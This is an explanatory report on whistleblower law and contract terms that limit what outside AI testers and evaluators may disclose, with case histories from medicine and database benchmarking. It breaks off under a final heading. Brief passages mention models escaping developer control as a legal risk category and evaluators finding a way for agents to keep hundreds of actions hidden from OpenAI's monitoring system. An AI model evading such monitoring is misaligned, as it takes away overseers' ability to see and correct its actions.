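A covered employee may report a lawful activity if she has reasonable cause to believe that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (The early version set the first figure at 100 people.) The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

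- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The virologist's finding that a model helps beginners grow a dangerous virus might qualify, unless the same information is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. If the developer pointed to a textbook, the virologist would have to explain what the model added, such as picking the right method out of dozens or correcting a beginner's mistakes.

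A physician's findings are much less likely to qualify. A chatbot that told diabetic patients to take ten times the right dose of insulin could kill more than 50 people, but they would die one at a time, and not in any of the three ways. Even a physician on the developer's own safety team couldn't report that danger as a catastrophic risk.

*Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for developers' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects every employee based in the state who reports a violation of SB 53 or another statute. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. They must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. An outside evaluator would notice if that summary exaggerated her role, but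 California doesn't protect her from the developer if she reports it, because she isn't the developer's employee.

### Can a contractor count as an employee?

In California, some people whom companies call contractors can also argue that they are legally employees. The state's Labor Code, which contains SB 53's whistleblower section, presumes that a person paid for her work is an employee. To rebut this, the company generally has to show that it doesn't control how she works, that her work falls outside its usual business, and that she has an independent trade in the same kind of work. The rule has many exceptions, but where it applies, a developer might struggle to argue that testing its models is outside its usual business.

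Removing contractors from the bill doesn't defeat this argument, because the presumption determines who counts as a contractor. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could argue that the law covers certain contractors, and LawAI thinks the best candidates are people who work full-time for one company on long contracts. The case for a red-teamer who works ten hours a year looks much weaker. She would also have to show that she was "responsible" for assessing the risk, and the developer may say that she only supplied evidence to the employees who were.

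Some lawyers already advise companies to plan for a broad reading of the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells developers to consider checking their service providers' contracts, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly responsible for one worker. This is cautious advice to clients, so it isn't strong evidence of how a court would rule.

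SB 53 still gives everyone else a way to report, because it orders California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports, but "may" review those from the public. Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so a dangerous answer in a test wouldn't count. The whistleblower section doesn't protect a tester who reports this way from her NDA unless she is a covered employee.

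### What a protected report achieves

If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to the developer's decision to punish her, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A judge can order the developer to stop the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing to do so would deter others from speaking up.

Whether whistleblowers can claim damages is less certain. Greenberg Traurig says covered employees may claim them for any harm they suffer. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 doesn't spell out compensation or back pay and still lets companies send disputes to private arbitration. The law's whistleblower section mentions only injunctions and legal fees, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, so Greenberg Traurig and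 Luskin could both be right. LawAI contrasts the $10,000 maximum fine for retaliation with the $1 million maximum for other breaches of SB 53.

Whoever receives a report may also have little power to act on it. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Luskin adds that it's unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". The virologist might therefore want to find out who could act on her report before taking any risk to make it.

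### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 as S.1792, and the House version is H.R.3460. Gitau and colleagues report that the bill covers independent contractors as well as employees. It has no 50-casualty threshold. A contractor could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and the chatbot's insulin advice might qualify.

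In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They write that the amendment strengthened the original by adding contractors. But a month earlier, Gitau and colleagues found that the original already covered contractors, and Sayidali and Koch worked on both pieces. Both accounts support the conclusion that the amendment covers contractors.

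As of 20 August 2026, these were still proposals, as was a third set of protections in a draft called the Great American AI Act. Congress often drops amendments before the defence bill becomes law, so an expert should check the final act before relying on this amendment.

The bill could cause particular trouble for outsiders because it protects a report of danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues say this condition has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. Suppose the virologist reports a dangerous answer and the developer replies that it has retrained the model. She no longer has access, so she can't test whether the retraining worked, though an employee could probably find out.

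### New York

New York's RAISE Act, another frontier AI law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days and requires more detailed safety frameworks.

For a contractor in New York, the state's general whistleblower law may matter more. LawAI says it covers contractors and protects people who report a significant danger, even if it threatens only one person. A self-employed physician should have a better chance of protection under this law than under California's, especially if she contracts directly with the developer. She could also report a developer's breach of the RAISE Act as unlawful conduct.

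### European Union law

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive, a general law from 2019, to reports of AI Act violations. Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the starting date. Besides employees, the directive protects self-employed people, volunteers, and anyone who works under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier, which includes many physicians who work through data vendors. Kodama and Chen describe the protection more narrowly, as covering employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

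Under the directive, a person isn't liable for breaking an NDA if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach and she met the directive's other conditions. She can't sign away her rights under the directive. It also forbids retaliation, such as cancelling a contract, against an organisation connected with her through work. This could help an evaluator whose employee had reported a developer.

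EU whistleblower protection applies only if the tester's report concerns a breach of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a known danger could be a breach. An American virologist who works from California under a Californian contract may have no claim in a European court, even if the developer sells the model in Europe.

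The European AI Office, which oversees the rules for these models, accepts reports through an online tool. It opened the tool before Article 87 took effect, so the first people to use it couldn't rely on the article's protection. Ganz and Koch, who both advised the office on its whistleblowing work, note in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) that the directive sets deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback.

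Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, also agree to have independent outside evaluators test new models, unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. Evaluators should get adequate access, information, time and resources. The code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model, and their access may include a version with few safeguards.

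Another measure in the code could protect those evaluators when they report their findings. Signatories promise not to retaliate "in any form" against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. The measure counts "legal action" as retaliation, so it covers a lawsuit for breaking an NDA. Kodama and Chen summarise it as a promise to employees, but the wording they quote is broader.

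Under the code, the information must come from work "performed for the Signatory". A physician's grading probably qualifies, since the developer uses it, even if a vendor pays her. METR might have to argue that an independent, unpaid evaluation is work performed for the developer. The code is a commitment that the European Commission enforces. It probably doesn't give an expert a right to sue, and Meta hasn't signed it.

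### A physician, a red-teamer and an evaluator

Suppose three people in California test the same unreleased model and find that it gives beginners expert-level help with a biological weapon. One is a physician who works through a data vendor, one is a red-teamer the developer pays directly, and one is an employee of an evaluation organisation. All three want to tell a government official what they found, but none knows of any law that has been broken.

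| Person | SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted | EU directive, if a member state's law applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician hired through a vendor | Almost certainly not | Doubtful, because she contracts with the vendor | Yes, if she reports a breach of the AI Act |
| Red-teamer paid directly | Only if a court treats her as an employee | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Evaluation organisation's employee | Probably not | Not against the developer | Probably, on the same condition |

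The physician has to worry about both the developer, whose secrets she knows, and the vendor, which decides whether she gets more work. Even if a California court treated her as the vendor's employee, SB 53 wouldn't restrain the vendor, because it applies only to frontier developers. She would need to persuade the court that the developer was also her employer. Her contract may help her more than the law does if, like HumanSignal's, it allows reports to government agencies.

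The red-teamer would gain the most from the federal bill, though its remedies suit salaried workers. If she lost ten hours of testing at $150 an hour, doubling her lost pay would give her $3,000, which might pay for a few hours of a lawyer's time. She could also seek compensation for other losses, but the bar on enforcing the NDA would probably be worth more to her.

Sayidali and colleagues say the federal proposals cover only people whom a company pays, which leaves out academics who test models for free. Even if the proposals covered volunteers, an award of double back pay would give them nothing, because they had no pay to lose.

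The evaluator works for an organisation other than the developer. Section 1102.5 could protect her from her employer if she reported a violation of law, but not from the developer, which is the one with a motive to punish her. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the federal bill would not protect her from the developer either, because she neither works for it nor contracts with it.

A tester employed by an outside firm has one argument that SB 53 covers her. The law defines a covered employee as "an employee" with responsibility for assessing risk, without specifying whose employee, and the legislature told courts to interpret the law liberally. She certainly is an employee who assesses risk. But the rest of the section is written as if covered employees work for the developer. For example, the developer must give every covered employee notice of her rights. LawAI says evaluation providers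 get no protection from retaliation.

### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect any "covered person", including anyone a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. That would cover the evaluator and an unpaid red-teamer with an NDA. Because a "person" can be an organisation, METR could bring its own claim. They would also widen the definition of "employer" to include any entity whose written contract lets it influence the person's work for the developer, whether or not it pays that person.

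The amendment would probably cover the physician if she tested an unreleased model on the developer's platform. If she graded answers from a chatbot already on sale, the system would be public, so to be covered she would need to show that her grading instructions were safety information. The definition also leaves out researchers who test a public model through an ordinary account.

In support, Gitau and colleagues cite *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower law for public companies also protects their contractors' employees. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the employees in that case were suing the contractor they worked for, whereas an evaluator needs protection from her employer's partner.

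Another proposed amendment would ban NDA terms that appear to forbid protected reports, as the SEC's rule does for reports of securities violations. The bill makes an NDA unenforceable after a protected report, but it doesn't stop a developer from asking people to sign one that appears to forbid reporting. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that broad NDAs deter people who don't know the agreements are unenforceable. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous survey in which one AI employee believed that using government channels would have broken confidentiality agreements, though a single answer doesn't show how common that belief is.

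The other proposals include:

- deleting the condition about the company's response;
- protecting reports of breaches of state AI laws;
- presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise;
- letting a court stop retaliation while a case continues;
- fining organisations up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation;
- prison sentences for individuals who deliberately retaliate;
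- protecting employees' shares and work visas.

The 90-day rule could help METR if a developer cut off its access soon after a report. It would help less if the developer honoured the current agreement but didn't offer another one. Developers usually grant access voluntarily, so it would be hard to prove that one had withheld future access as punishment.

The two groups' documents differ on whether to protect experts who go public. Gitau and colleagues, including Koch, would protect an expert who told the press when official channels had failed or were futile, or when the danger was serious and imminent. In the same month, Ganz and Koch advised against proposing this in the United States because it would be unprecedented there.

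### Trade secrets and unfounded reports

Opponents worry that a broad law would let people take valuable secrets. The Institute for Law & AI, which supports new protections, considers this concern valid. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's employee and obtain the rival's methods without penalty. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals reproduce it. Outside testers increase both risks because there are more of them and some work for several developers.

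Wilson and colleagues reply that a person can often report the result of a safety test without revealing how the developer trained the model. If she needs a trade secret as evidence, she can give it to the authorities in confidence. They also say there are few examples of whistleblowers harming a company by publishing its trade secrets. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the law has rarely protected people who publish trade secrets.

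SB 53 protects secrets by exempting covered employees' reports from California's public-records law and requiring officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to other parts of government. The same safeguards could apply to contractors' reports. Removing contractors from the bill therefore added little protection beyond what these safeguards could have provided, but it reduced the number of people who might report embarrassing information to the state.

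Unfounded reports are a greater concern with outsiders than with employees. An evaluator who spent three weeks with an early snapshot may not know that the developer has since fixed a problem she found, so she could have reasonable cause to believe in a danger that no longer exists. If she reported it, the developer would have to spend time answering officials and might become more reluctant to show outsiders early versions.

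But a mistaken report made in confidence does much less damage than a mistaken article, and the developer can show its later tests to the official who receives the report. Wilson and colleagues accept that some protected whistleblowers will be honestly mistaken. The usual test is whether the whistleblower reasonably believed the claim, which screens out invented ones. Ganz and Koch would judge this by what someone with similar expertise would have believed in the same circumstances. Legislators could also limit outsiders' protection to reports made to a designated office with technical staff, an idea the Institute for Law & AI suggests for reports that may contain trade secrets.

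From 1 January 2027, California's law requires the Attorney General to publish an annual, anonymised report on the disclosures it has reviewed from covered employees. The law doesn't require a similar report for contractors and outside evaluators.

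## How have other fields dealt with contracts that silence experts?

Whistleblower laws can help experts report a danger to an official, but they rarely help them publish a paper. Drug researchers, hospital doctors and database specialists have worked under contracts that stopped them from publishing ordinary findings about a product. Each field has since loosened those contracts somewhat, in different ways.

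### Betty Dong's thyroid study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, the maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare it with three competing versions of the same hormone. Both sides expected Synthroid to do best. Rennie (1997) describes what happened next in *Thyroid Storm*. He was an editor at JAMA, the medical journal that eventually published the study, so he wasn't neutral, but he quotes the contract and cites the correspondence.

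Dong's patients took all four drugs in random order, each for at least six weeks. By the end of 1990 she had found that the drugs were interchangeable by the general criteria of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), her team estimated that patients and insurers would save $356 million a year if half the prescriptions were for generic versions.

Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. Two university investigations found only minor problems, and JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994. Dong withdrew it twelve days before publication. Under her contract, her data was "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent", and the university had told her it wouldn't defend the authors if Boots sued.

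Dong had thought the clause was routine, and a university lawyer had reassured her that such contracts had never prevented publication. But Boots now had more at stake because it was about to sell its drug business, which the chemical company BASF bought in March 1995 for $1.4 billion. METR had a similarly informal understanding with OpenAI about its GPT-5.6 Sol report. A company that has never used a veto may start when a result would hurt it enough.

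While Dong couldn't publish, three company employees published her data in another journal without crediting her team, and reached the opposite conclusion. The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. That November, the FDA told the company it had marketed Synthroid unlawfully, and noted that it had not disclosed Dong's results. Within weeks, the company stopped blocking publication. JAMA published the paper in April 1997, after a delay Rennie puts at about seven years.

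Rennie thinks the university could have ended the dispute sooner by asking a judge whether the clause letting the company veto publication was reasonable. The university's own rules forbade such a veto, and the company knew that the university expected its staff to publish. Nobody tested that argument in court, so it gives an AI tester with a similar contract little to rely on.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

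Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular transfusions. She published encouraging results in 1995, but as her trials continued, she found iron building up in the livers of patients who took the drug as instructed.

*The Drug Trial* (Martyn, 2005), a review of a book about the case, outlines the events. In 1996 Olivieri told Apotex, which made the drug and partly funded the work, that she meant to inform the patients. Apotex disagreed with her interpretation, ended the trials and invoked a confidentiality agreement. One of her contracts let the company block disclosure of the data for a year after a trial ended. She presented her results at a scientific meeting anyway and published them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998. The hospital removed her from her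 post and later reinstated her.

A committee of three professors examined the dispute for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), which had supported Olivieri. Apotex, the hospital and the University of Toronto declined to take part. CAUT's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (2001) concludes that sponsors must not be allowed to infringe the rights of patients or investigators, and warns that many Canadian institutions still had the same policy gaps. CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* covers later decisions by three independent bodies and Olivieri's exoneration.

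A one-year wait might be tolerable for a paper about drug prices, but much too long for a patient deciding whether to take tomorrow's dose. Similarly, an expert who finds a dangerous answer in an AI checkpoint that nobody uses can wait longer than one who finds it in a product patients are consulting.

### What journals and universities changed

When Dong signed her contract in 1988, the University of California already allowed sponsors only 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 days if they wanted to file a patent. But the university had no general requirement for a central office to review such contracts until 1993, so nobody stopped her from signing away her right to publish.

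In a 2004 survey of 107 American medical schools, about 85 per cent said they would reject a contract clause that let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells researchers to avoid agreements that limit their access to the data or their freedom to publish, and editors may refuse a paper if the sponsor controlled the decision to publish.

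To find out how common publication agreements were, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, read the protocols, or detailed plans, of randomised trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Companies sponsored or supported 647 of the trials, and 456 of those protocols mentioned a publication agreement:

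- 393 (86 per cent) let the company reject a paper or at least review it first;
- 39 (9 per cent) put no limits on the researchers;
- 24 (5 per cent) referred to a separate document that Kasenda and colleagues couldn't see.

The 86 per cent figure covers both vetoes and review rights, so it is not the share of companies with a veto. Kasenda and colleagues had recorded the two separately but combined them because the wording was so ambiguous. An earlier Danish study of 88 protocols, which they cite, found that the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

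Kasenda and colleagues then compared the protocols with the published articles. In 240 published trials the company had a right to review or reject the paper, but only 45 articles reported this. Another 177 didn't mention an agreement, and 18 suggested that the researchers had been free to publish as they liked. METR usually discloses who could approve or redact its reports, so its readers are better informed.

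Researchers published 61 per cent of the trials with a company right of review or veto and 72 per cent of those without limits. The second group contained only 39 trials, and Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether a company had blocked a paper, so the difference doesn't show that the agreements prevented publication. The committees also approved the protocols more than twenty years ago, when journals and universities were still tightening their rules, so the study can't show how well those rules work now.

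AI testing has only parts of this system. A university can screen the contracts it signs with a developer, but a professor who grades answers for a data vendor in her spare time signs her own contract. Rutgers' review of Nathan C. Walker's work for Handshake covered conflicts of interest, not his freedom to publish. Medical journals can apply their rules to a study of a chatbot, but METR and OpenAI publish most of their evaluations on their own websites, where those rules don't apply.

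### Electronic health records

Companies that sell electronic health record software used to put clauses in their contracts that restricted what doctors and hospitals could say about it. If a screen cut off the end of a drug's name, a doctor might not have been allowed to show a screenshot to colleagues at another hospital with the same system.

Congress dealt with these contracts in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which gave the health secretary one year to make free communication a condition of certification for health software. The final rule didn't appear until May 2020. The eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications* covers communication about six subjects: the software's usability, how well it exchanges data with other systems, its security, users' experiences, the developer's business practices on exchanging records, and how people have used the product.

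On those subjects, a developer can't stop anyone from communicating "any information whatsoever", including trade secrets, for five purposes:

- making a disclosure required by law;
- telling government agencies, accreditation organisations or patient safety organisations about adverse events, hazards and other unsafe conditions;
- telling government agencies about cybersecurity threats and incidents;
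- telling government agencies about unlawful practices, including obstruction of data exchange;
- telling the certification authorities that the developer has broken their rules.

The protection for reports of hazards applies even if nobody has broken a law, a situation that American whistleblower laws often don't cover. It also includes the developer's own staff and contractors, so a similar rule for AI would protect paid testers.

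The developer may impose five kinds of restriction on communications with anyone else, such as a newspaper or a doctor at another hospital. The last column of the table gives an analogy to AI testing for each one.

| What the developer may restrict | Limits on the restriction | What a similar rule would mean for an AI tester |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by its employees and contractors | None, outside the five protected purposes | A paid red-teamer might still be unable to publish |
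| Features that users can't see, such as source code and algorithms | None, outside the five protected purposes | Weights and training methods would stay secret, but answers on the screen would not |
| Use or disclosure of its intellectual property | No broader than necessary, and must allow fair use | She could quote a short passage from a copyrighted guide to criticise it |
| Screenshots and videos | It may forbid alterations, apart from notes and resizing, and limit the amount to what is relevant | She could show the wrong dose, but not necessarily the whole conversation |
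| Knowledge gained only from testing before release | Ends when the product goes on sale | An unpaid tester could discuss the product after its launch |

The first and last rows show that the rule treats two kinds of tester very differently. A hospital doctor who tries an early version as a customer can talk about the product once it is on sale, but a doctor whom the developer pays as a contractor may have to stay silent, except for the five protected purposes. Most of the experts whom AI developers and data vendors hire are in the contractor's position. The rule also doesn't make clear whether even the doctor who was a customer could describe a fault that the developer fixed before release. The virologist has the same problem with the answer she got in March.

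The *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, explains how the rule works. For example, one screenshot may be enough to show a shortened drug name. A video of a slow ordering screen can run long enough to show the delay, but needn't include the log-in. Developers may still answer false statements and sue over copyright, but they may not intimidate or retaliate against someone for a protected communication.

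People sometimes obey clauses that are no longer valid, so the rule also required developers to notify customers every year that they wouldn't enforce the old restrictions, until they had removed them from their contracts. A developer that enforces an old restriction can lose its certification.

That threat is serious because a developer without a certificate would have very few customers. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, pays hospitals and doctors less if they don't take part in a scheme that requires certified software, as the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains. In 2024, 99 per cent of hospitals and 91 per cent of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*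 (2026).

In October 2026 ONC removed 14 of its 60 technical criteria for certification, but the communications rule seems to still be in place. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet on the original proposal, doesn't list it among the conditions due to change.

American developers don't need a comparable certificate to sell a frontier model, so no agency can threaten to withdraw one over an NDA. The health-records rule might protect a doctor who criticises an AI feature in a certified records system, but only against the company that sells the system. It wouldn't change her contract with the developer that trained the model.

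### The DeWitt clause

In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues tested the speed of several databases and published the results, which showed that Oracle's was very slow. According to DeWitt in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of DeWitt's department and demanded that the university fire DeWitt. The university refused.

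Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing test results without its approval, and most of its competitors copied the idea. People in the industry call this a DeWitt clause. IBM still didn't have one in 2002, which DeWitt thought was to its credit.

Some researchers responded by hiding product names. Olsson and Xin's *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) says this is why academic papers often compare systems with names like "DBMS-X". Researchers can still show that a new method beats an existing product, but customers can't use the paper to choose between products. According to Cube's *DeWitt Clause, or Can You Benchmark a Database*, others don't run the tests at all because they know they couldn't publish the results.

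Anonymity would work even less well for frontier AI. Few companies build the most capable models, so readers could often guess which model a report described. Anonymity also wouldn't satisfy contracts like OpenAI's supplier terms, under which a model's answers are confidential even if nobody names the model.

Competition has weakened the DeWitt clause more than any law has. Databricks, the database company where Olsson and Xin work, dropped its clause in November 2021. Its new terms let it test the product of any competitor that tests Databricks and publish the results, whatever the competitor's licence says. The database blog Small Datum (2020) had quoted a similar term from Amazon's cloud business almost two years earlier. SingleStore, another database company, has also dropped its DeWitt clause.

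Databricks had a commercial reason to be generous, since it had just set an official speed record and wanted people to compare it with its competitors. Its reciprocal term also doesn't help a professor, who has no product for Databricks to test in return and is still bound by every other company's licence.

Many contracts still contain the clause. Luu writes in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* that Oracle still forbids publishing benchmarks. benchANT, which measures database performance, found such clauses in newer products that store data for AI applications, and some forbid customers even to run a test. Dicken explains in *Transparency in benchmarking* that the database company PlanetScale now allows publication, except for features it is still testing.

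Competition already keeps most results about released AI models public, because developers want to show that their models beat the others. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models. Competition gives developers much less reason to publish results from an unreleased snapshot, because no customer is choosing whether to buy it.

### When the details are dangerous

People in medicine and the database industry could demand freedom to publish without worrying much about what a paper contained. Nobody can use the knowledge that a generic drug works as well as Synthroid, or that a database is slow, to hurt a patient or build a weapon. In AI testing, publishing the full details of a finding may be more dangerous than keeping them secret.

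Security flaws in health-record software are the closest comparison. Describing a flaw can help criminals steal patients' data, yet the federal rule protects public discussion of a product's security, with some listed exceptions. But the developer can usually repair the software, which it can't do with a recipe for a virus.

Database tests and red-team results also differ in how other people can check them. PlanetScale requires anyone who publishes a test to include everything needed to repeat it, which is good practice for databases. A red-teamer who followed that rule would have to publish the jailbreak. She could instead give the details to a second evaluator, who would confirm the result in private, but readers would then have to trust them both.

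This objection applies to only some of the work. A cardiologist who reports that a chatbot told one in ten heart attack patients to rest at home doesn't give anyone a new way to cause harm. Her finding is much more like Dong's than like instructions for making a virus, and the same is probably true of most medical grading.

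## Which contract terms would protect secrets and still let experts speak?

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators editorial freedom in September 2026, then spent weeks negotiating what that meant. Some terms they agreed to that autumn could protect secrets without silencing experts, such as letting the developer redact a report but not block it. Other useful terms, such as a deadline for the developer's review, don't seem to appear in any public agreement.

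### The negotiations of autumn 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters, OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence", but said developers must be able to protect sensitive information.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter, since signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they also argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, doesn't meet that condition, because it belongs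 to the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is one page long and doesn't specify how these reviews should work. A company could therefore claim to have kept its pledge even if it never published the reviewer's report.

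Meanwhile, the companies and the evaluators were negotiating in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Neither answer contradicts the sources, because a company can control a report closely through redactions alone. But the sources were anonymous, so the agreements that followed are better evidence of what the companies would accept.

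On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms with METR the next day. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic can redact only passages in narrow categories set in advance. In return, METR's team must keep its work secret even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

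### OpenAI's agreements in November

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. OpenAI may redact confidential information before any of them publishes, but the other terms vary.

Apollo has the clearest right to explain redactions, but it didn't get the private interviews METR requested in October. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. According to Infobae, Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI. An engineer with something awkward to say would know that OpenAI had arranged the conversation.

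METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote quoted by thezvi that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. The passage he quotes describes METR's access in some detail but doesn't mention whether METR may disclose redactions.

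For models that OpenAI uses only internally, the ban on Transluce publishing results has the same effect as a veto, although OpenAI hasn't called it one. In a second project, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks, Transluce would receive information on how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model. The public would learn more from this project if Transluce could publish its findings.

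Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. A team studying a model's internals needs access to different material from one reviewing safety tests, but that doesn't justify different rules on whether assessors may tell readers that something is missing.

The table lists eight terms that could give experts more freedom. It covers agreements and policies whose wording or main points are public.

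| Term | Who supports it | Where it already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction instead of approval | Evaluators; Anthropic and OpenAI, for some projects | Anthropic with METR; OpenAI with Apollo |
| Redaction statement | METR | Anthropic with METR; OpenAI with Apollo |
| Deadline after which silence counts as consent | METR wants timely publication | No known agreement |
| Fixed end to secrecy | OpenAI, for some researchers | OpenAI's researcher terms, except for trade secrets |
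| Carve-out for regulators and legislatures | Whistleblower groups | HumanSignal's terms, for government agencies |
| Freedom to reuse one's own tests | No prominent campaign | Mercor's policy, for skills but not the work itself |
| Public contract terms | Evaluators who have adopted the AEF-1 standard | In part, in evaluators' disclosures |
| Protection from losing access | The evaluators' letter | No known agreement; the EU code bans retaliation |

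### Redaction instead of approval

A developer that may only redact secrets from an expert's draft, rather than approve or reject the draft, can no longer block an embarrassing conclusion. It also has to pay someone to read the draft and mark what to remove.

What an expert can publish depends on what the developer may redact. If the developer can remove only the recipe, the virologist who received a dangerous answer in March can still report that the model gave it. If the developer can remove any non-public information, it can cut the answer, the date and the fact that she tested the model, leaving her nothing to publish. A contract should therefore list what the developer may redact, as Anthropic reportedly does for METR.

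A developer that insists on a veto can at least limit it to non-public information. OpenAI could have blocked conclusions in METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report, but METR was free to publish the parts that relied only on information that had since become public. If OpenAI added the same limit to its supplier terms, the virologist could publish an article about designing test questions without asking permission, and OpenAI's secrets would still be protected.

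Under another METR arrangement, for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic therefore couldn't publish wording that METR rejected. It is less clear whether Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing at all.

### Telling readers what is missing

In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) judged the company's redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the public reasons for them. This assessment is more useful than a note that the company removed "some confidential details", because those details could be anything from a server's name to the main evidence.

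A redaction statement reveals no secret, but it can cause the developer trouble. METR's disclosure that Anthropic had removed important evidence gave Liam Byrne, the British committee chair, a reason to demand the full report. Some developers may refuse the clause to avoid such demands, but the demands are also a good reason for evaluators to insist on it.

OpenAI's monitoring system is a harder case, because outsiders might use even a vague description of a weakness to find it. METR and Redwood couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their October summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two evaluators had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, although the evaluators haven't checked. If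 it has, OpenAI could now let them describe the redacted material with much less risk.

A good statement would also cover evidence the evaluator never received, since a developer can withhold a document instead of redacting it later. Apollo's agreement partly does this by letting Apollo list the questions it couldn't assess.

### Deadlines and end dates

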